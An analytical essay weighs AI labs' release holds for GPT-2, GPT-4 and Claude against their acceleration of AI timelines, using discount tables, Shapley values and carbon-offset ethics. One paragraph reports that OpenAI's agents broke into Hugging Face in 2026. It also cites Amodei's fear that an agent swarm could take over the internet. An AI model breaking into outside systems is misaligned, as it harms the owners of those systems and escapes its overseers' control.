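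OpenAI defended early release by arguing that people and institutions adjust better to a gradual transition. Alexander objected that this argument does not support releasing models as quickly as OpenAI did. In his view, a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would wait after each release until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could. But ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot had come out within three months of each other, GPT-4 was on its way, and he thought nobody could claim that society had even partly adapted.

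Alexander also set out what he calls the fire alarm argument for going faster. At some point an AI will do something frightening enough that governments and labs respond seriously. It would be much better for that to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before, and going faster now might lengthen the interval. He was not convinced that going faster now would leave more time later, or that companies and governments would respond well once the danger was clear.

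The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and within weeks labs had paused some of their training. In September, Amodei cited the break-in as one of two reasons he now favoured slowing down. So an alarming incident changed behaviour even though it did little damage. But Amodei also feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Such a swarm would not be superintelligence, but if he is right, the incident came much closer to five months before serious danger than to five years before it.

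### Two months in 2019 against one in 2026

Suppose people worried about AI sped up its arrival by two months through their work in 2019, then delayed it by one month with a pause in 2026. All the figures in this table use the value of one month in 2026 as the unit.

| How the value of a month changes | Value of a month in 2019 | Lost in 2019 | Gained in 2026 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves by 2026, because early preparation lasts | 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
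| Stays the same | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Doubles in seven years | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubles every three and a half years | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Doubles every two years | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |

If every month counts equally, the world is a month worse off. The delay outweighs the acceleration if a month in 2026 is worth more than twice as much as a month in 2019, which requires the value of a month to grow by only a little over 10% a year.

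A ratio well above two is easy to defend for experiments on models, since there was so little to experiment on in 2019. A ratio near one is more reasonable for training researchers and building institutions. How to combine the two depends on which kind of preparation matters more, which nobody has measured. A ratio of about four seems a fair guess for someone who agrees with Christiano, but someone who expects safety to come mostly from laws could reasonably still judge the net effect negative.

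The higher weight for 2026 also assumes that advanced AI is close. If it is still 20 years away, the models of 2026 may eventually look as uninformative as GPT-2 does now. The higher weight applies to acceleration as well as delay. If Mythos sped up the field by a day in 2026, that cancels a full day of delay from OpenAI's training pause, even if a day was worth little in 2019.

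## How should the entries be added up and credited?

Comparing the total length of the release delays with the estimated acceleration involves several mistakes, even for someone who values every month equally. The holds lasted about nine months for GPT-2, seven for GPT-4 and three to eight for the first Claude, or 19–24 months in total. (The range for Claude runs up to ChatGPT's launch and leaves out the early-March starting date, which Tom Brown seems to contradict.) The central estimate of how much safety-minded staff at OpenAI shortened timelines, which rests on Greenblatt's guess, is about one year, so this comparison makes the delays appear to exceed the acceleration by months.

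### Mistakes in the simple sum

The GPT-4 and Claude holds overlapped. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Anthropic was withholding Claude when ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so adding the holds together counts the autumn of 2022 twice. If GPT-4's seven-month hold began in mid-August, the overlap is three to three and a half months, and the three holds cover only 16 to 20.5 months of calendar time.

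Subtracting both the overlap between the Claude and GPT-4 delays and the months OpenAI spent turning GPT-4 into a product would remove some of the same weeks twice. By the earlier estimate, caution added only about two months to GPT-4's wait, starting in roughly mid-January 2023. By then ChatGPT had already ended the period in which withholding Claude mattered, so the two delays don't overlap once the product work is excluded.

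The simple sum also compares nominal delays with net acceleration. The 19–24 months are how long labs kept models private, while Greenblatt's guess is about when advanced AI arrives. Claims about acceleration need the same conversion if they are about products. If OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by three years, and a quarter of that shift carried through to advanced AI, then OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by nine months. However, a rate estimated from a 15-week shift may not hold over several years.

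Setting one person's acceleration against a whole lab's delay would be just as misleading. Christiano's estimate of a few days' acceleration covers only his own work between 2017 and 2020. He left OpenAI before the GPT-4 and Claude delays, so he can share credit only for the GPT-2 delay. If that delay slowed AI by four days and a hundred people (an invented number) deserve equal credit for it, his share is about an hour.

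Finally, a lab can withhold only a model that it has built, and building it may have sped up AI. Whether the lab deserves credit for withholding the model depends on what that decision is compared with.

### Compared with what?

If Anthropic would otherwise have built Claude and released it at once, withholding the model was a gain, because it probably delayed the public's awakening to AI by one to two months. If Anthropic would otherwise never have existed, withholding Claude only made a loss smaller, because rumours of the model reportedly still sped up ChatGPT's release.

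Both comparisons are legitimate, but they suit different questions. The first is appropriate for judging Anthropic's decision in 2022, since the model already existed and the company had to choose what to do with it. The second is appropriate for judging whether founding the company shortened timelines. It is a mistake to claim credit for the delay under one comparison and ignore the acceleration under the other.

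It is much harder to say what would have happened without any safety-minded labs. In a speculative story posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer imagines a world where nobody worried about advanced AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs develop language models as routine office infrastructure. The public first notices them in 2025, when they start to clear help-desk queues. Nobody budgets for guardrails. Investment grows slowly at first, but chips keep improving, so companies can scale up very quickly once they discover how much better larger models are. By 2027 they have mostly caught up with the schedule in *AI 2027*, but have done far less work on safety.

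In that world the awakening comes more than two years later than it did, yet advanced AI arrives at about the same time. The net acceleration caused by the safety-minded labs would then be close to zero, however much they sped things up in 2020. The writer says the story is not evidence and uses it to challenge people who assume, with no better evidence, that AI would have come much later without these labs.

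The story depends on late starters catching up almost completely. If catching up can erase a two-year delay by 2027, it can also erase the month or two gained by withholding Claude, so anyone who accepts the story has to give up the credit for the holds as well. The remaining difference is in how much safety work people did, which may matter more than the date but does not belong in a tally of months.

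The same consistency applies to weaker versions of the argument. A lab can argue that it deserves less blame for acceleration because its rivals would soon have scaled up anyway. But this also implies that those rivals could soon have supplied whatever the lab withheld, which reduces the value of its delays.

### Sharing credit between labs

When Habryka claimed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of investment would have, Christiano complained that such claims add up to far too much. He listed other things someone could credit with a large effect, including OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, decisions by Google's leaders and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer. He said that such causes together explain 100% of the variation in AI investment, not 100,000%.

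Habryka defended his figure by estimating how much AI investment varies, and Christiano then made a point in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up to the total variance, but the effects themselves can add up to much more than the typical variation. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each be worth $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Their effects sum to $1 trillion, and this can be correct because in any given year some causes push investment up and others push it down, so they largely cancel.

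This defence does not cover causes that have an effect only in combination. Suppose ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by four weeks and needed both OpenAI's researchers and Microsoft's money. Removing either would have prevented the entire acceleration, so adding their separate effects gives eight weeks.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit in such cases. It treats the parties as joining one at a time, and each party's share is the average of what its arrival adds to the result over every possible order. The shares always add up to the total, and parties that make the same difference get the same share.

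In an example with invented dates, Lab A could release a chatbot on 1 September 2022 and Lab B on 1 November. Either release would start the rush into AI, but both labs wait until 1 December.

| Who waits | When the rush begins | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 1 September | None |
| Only Lab A | 1 November | 2 months |
| Only Lab B | 1 September | None |
| Both labs | 1 December | 3 months |

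If Lab A joins first, its waiting adds two months, and Lab B's then adds one. If Lab B joins first, its waiting adds nothing, because Lab A would still release in September. Lab A's waiting then adds all three months. On average, Lab A gets 2.5 months and Lab B gets half a month, for a total of three. If we instead credited each lab with the delay its waiting added given that the other waited, Lab A would get three months and Lab B one. That total of four counts November twice, because both labs were waiting then, whereas the Shapley value splits November between them.

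The usual mistake in adding up acceleration is to count too little. Suppose Lab A alone would bring advanced AI forward by ten months and Lab B alone by six, but the two together bring it forward by only twelve because they duplicate much of each other's work. AI would arrive six months later without Lab A and two months later without Lab B. These effects add up to eight months, which leaves four of the twelve credited to neither lab. The Shapley value assigns all twelve, with eight going to Lab A and four to Lab B.

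Judging each lab only by what would have happened without it can make the labs look too good. Two labs can each get credit for the same month of delay, and each can excuse its acceleration by arguing that the other would have caused it anyway.

One problem with the Shapley value is that the shares depend on whom we count as a separate party. If Lab A could wait only if both its chief executive and its board agreed, and we count them as two parties, they get two and two thirds months between them. Lab B's share falls from half a month to a third of a month, although nobody has done anything differently.

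Shapley values are also a poor guide to what to do next. One forum commenter gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to resuscitate a patient himself, and who might earn a share of the credit for saving the patient even though he injured the patient's spine. A lab deciding whether to release a model next week should ask what the release would change. Shapley values are useful afterwards, for dividing a total that somebody has already estimated.

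### Can a delay make up for earlier acceleration?

Suppose a lab brought advanced AI forward by a month and later delayed it by a month. The arrival date is unchanged, but the lab may still have done something wrong. Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in the case of people who emit greenhouse gases and then pay to offset them.

Barry and Cullity (2021) argue that pairing a risky act with one that reduces risk makes both permissible in some cases but not in others. In their simplest example, a man's boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death downstream. If he also runs a machine that removes 100 units from the river, the people downstream face no more risk than if he had stayed at home, so the trip is permissible.

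A lab that delays a release is less like that machine than like a boater who releases 60 units instead of 100. It adds less acceleration than it would have, but more than if it had never built the model. To remove acceleration it had already caused, a lab would have to make the field slower than it would have been without the lab. It could, for example, hire researchers who would otherwise work for rivals and then pause. Withholding Claude probably did not do this, since the awakening still came sooner than if Anthropic had never built the model.

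*When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (Berkey 2024) discusses two further cases from Barry and Cullity's paper. In one, people downstream pay the boater to extract 100 units. He does so, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. He cannot use the extraction to excuse the trip, because he already owed the extraction to the people who paid him.

This resembles additionality, the test for carbon credits under which a reduction counts only if it would not have happened anyway. The same test cut GPT-4's seven months to about two. The boater's contract suggests a stricter test, under which caution the lab already owed doesn't count either. If every company has a duty to do safety testing before selling a model that can explain how to make dangerous chemicals, GPT-4's remaining two months earn no credit, even if a more reckless company would have skipped the testing. Claude's hold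 has a stronger claim to credit under this test, unless labs also have a duty not to start a race.

The other case is relevant to the argument that if a careful lab did not build powerful models, a reckless one would. The boater's neighbour, Ned, plans a trip that would release 100 units. The boater pays Ned to stay at home and goes out himself. The river is no dirtier than if Ned had gone, but Barry and Cullity still consider the boater's trip wrong, because they give no credit for preventing someone else's pollution.

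Berkey agrees when the boater has no way to clean the river, because the boater is then using Ned's bad intentions to excuse a trip that nobody should take. But if the boater could have cleaned it with an extractor for the same price, Berkey thinks the people downstream have much less reason to object to his paying off Ned instead. This exception doesn't help AI labs much, because they have no reliable way to remove acceleration and their rivals kept developing AI.

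Foerster (2019), in *Moral Offsetting*, distinguishes two things a good act might cancel. He describes Jeff, who gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities so that he can eat meat. The donation might make eating meat permissible, or eating meat might remain wrong while the donation keeps Jeff from becoming a worse person overall.

Foerster sets conditions for calling something a moral offset, and the labs' release delays have trouble meeting two of them. It must be possible to do the good act without the bad one, but nobody can withhold a model without building it. A delay could at most offset separate, earlier work, such as what Anthropic's founders did on GPT-3. The person must also intend the good act to make up for the bad one, but the labs gave other reasons. OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 to prevent misuse, and Amodei says Anthropic withheld Claude to avoid a race.

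Whether an offset can make a wrong act permissible depends on the moral theory. One version of consequentialism requires the best available combination of acts, so Jeff acts wrongly because he could have donated and skipped the meat. A lab would similarly act wrongly if it could have been careful about releases without speeding up the field. Another version compares an act only with what the person would otherwise have done. Jeff would not have donated as a vegetarian, so this version allows him to eat meat. Kantian ethics mostly rules out offsetting, because helping one person does not make it acceptable to treat another merely as a means.

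Foerster thinks blame is easier to offset. Someone who donates a kidney to a stranger mainly to make up for eating meat would still deserve a lot of praise, provided they also cared somewhat about helping. By the same reasoning, Anthropic can deserve praise for giving up a possible lead in consumer AI even if this delayed advanced AI by only a few days.

Others doubt that even a perfectly matched offset repairs the harm. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects the view that emitting and offsetting is morally the same as not emitting. On that view, an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without guilt by paying $210. John, Askell and Wilkinson (2024), in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, compare offsetting to arson. Their arsonist burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in other countries and saves at least as many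 lives. The donation clearly does not excuse the fire. They argue that carbon offsetting works the same way because weather is chaotic. Emitting in one place and planting trees in another changes where and when storms occur, which harms some people who would otherwise have been safe.

*Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* (Barry and Cullity, 2022) answers a similar objection by comparing offsetting to shaking the bag before a lottery that decides who will be harmed. Shaking the bag probably changes who loses, but it makes nobody more likely to lose. *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson, 2024) accepts that offsets probably move harms from some people to others, but argues that this need not be unjust.

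The idea of an offset fits AI timelines better than it fits weather, because advanced AI arrives on the same date for everyone. A lab that restored the original date would therefore restore everyone's time to prepare. It would not undo the other effects of acceleration. Withholding a model in 2026 does not help someone who lost work to a chatbot in 2023, and a later launch delay by one company does not end a rivalry between companies.

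Offsets that come late leave some of the harm in place. Barry and Cullity calculate that if offsets lag a year behind emissions that stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, about a thousandth of the harm remains. On the estimate they use, one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by six months in total, and the offsets would reduce that to about four hours. Lateness matters more for a lab, because a delay after advanced AI arrives offsets nothing.

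### The three holds against the acceleration

Greenblatt's guess is the closest match in scope for all three holds. The table compares them with his central estimate of one year and with both ends of his range, six months and three years. The table stops in March 2023 because his guess dates from that year. A share above 100% means the delays outweigh the acceleration.

The "months that count" exclude GPT-4's product work, Claude's launch preparation and the last part of GPT-2's hold, when an equally capable model was already public. They are also adjusted for a 50% chance that launching Claude would not have started a rush. The next column uses the earlier estimates for each hold: at most a few days for GPT-2, a pass-through of 0.5–7.5% for GPT-4 and 7–27% for Claude. Each of the last two columns applies a single pass-through range to every hold. The lower range comes from Christiano's guesses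 about ChatGPT, and the higher one is close to what Habryka's guesses imply.

| | Nominal delay | Months that count | Net delay, rate suited to each hold | Net delay at 7–27% | Net delay at 50–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 9 months | 6 months | 0–4 days | 13–49 days | 3–6 months |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | 7 months | 2 months | 0–5 days | 4–16 days | 1–2 months |
| Claude, 2022 | 3–8 months | 1.5 months | 3–12 days | 3–12 days | 0.75–1.5 months |
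| All three holds | 19–24 months | 9.5 months | 3–21 days | 3–11 weeks | 4.75–9.5 months |
| Share of 6 months' acceleration | 317–400% | 158% | 2–11% | 11–43% | 79–158% |
| Share of 1 year's acceleration | 158–200% | 79% | 1–6% | 6–21% | 40–79% |
| Share of 3 years' acceleration | 53–67% | 26% | Under 2% | 2–7% | 13–26% |

Greenblatt did not say whether his guess already accounts for release delays. If it does, subtracting the delays would count them twice. In that case, the percentages would show how much larger the acceleration would have been without the delays.

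The table favors Anthropic because it counts the delay from withholding Claude but not the acceleration from building it. By the earlier estimate, building Claude brought the awakening forward by just under two months, and would have brought it forward by a little over three if Anthropic had not withheld the model. Withholding Claude therefore offset slightly less than half of the acceleration from building it.

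The commenter who blamed Anthropic for three to five months of acceleration was counting what remained after the company had withheld Claude. Adding back the hold's 1.5 months gives 4.5–6.5 months of acceleration, of which the hold offset between a quarter and a third. This fraction does not depend on the pass-through, because both figures measure changes in product release dates and would shrink by the same proportion.

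The delays outweigh the acceleration in only a few cells of the table. Those cells use nominal delays, omit the pass-through adjustment, or combine six months of acceleration with a pass-through above 63%. If the acceleration was one year, the delays don't offset it even at a pass-through of 100%. If it was three months, which is near the bottom of the defensible range, the delays break even at a pass-through of 32%, just above Christiano's range.

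These results depend heavily on GPT-2, which supplies six of the 9.5 months. A high pass-through is hard to justify for a model that could not do useful research and whose method OpenAI published on the first day. Without GPT-2, the remaining 3.5 months could not offset six months of acceleration even at 100% pass-through. Giving early months less weight would also shrink GPT-2's entry, though it would shrink the acceleration from the same years too.

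The favourable combination also mixes two views of how technology develops. Its high pass-through fits Habryka's emphasis on particular people and decisions, while its small acceleration fits Christiano's emphasis on fundamentals. If Christiano's view is right, a pass-through of 7–27% naturally goes with six months of acceleration, and the delays recover 11–43% of it. If Habryka's is right, a pass-through of 50–100% naturally goes with something closer to three years of acceleration, and the delays recover 13–26% of it. Neither man has endorsed these pairings, but each pairing applies a single view to both the pass-through and the acceleration, and the delays don't fully offset the acceleration in either case.
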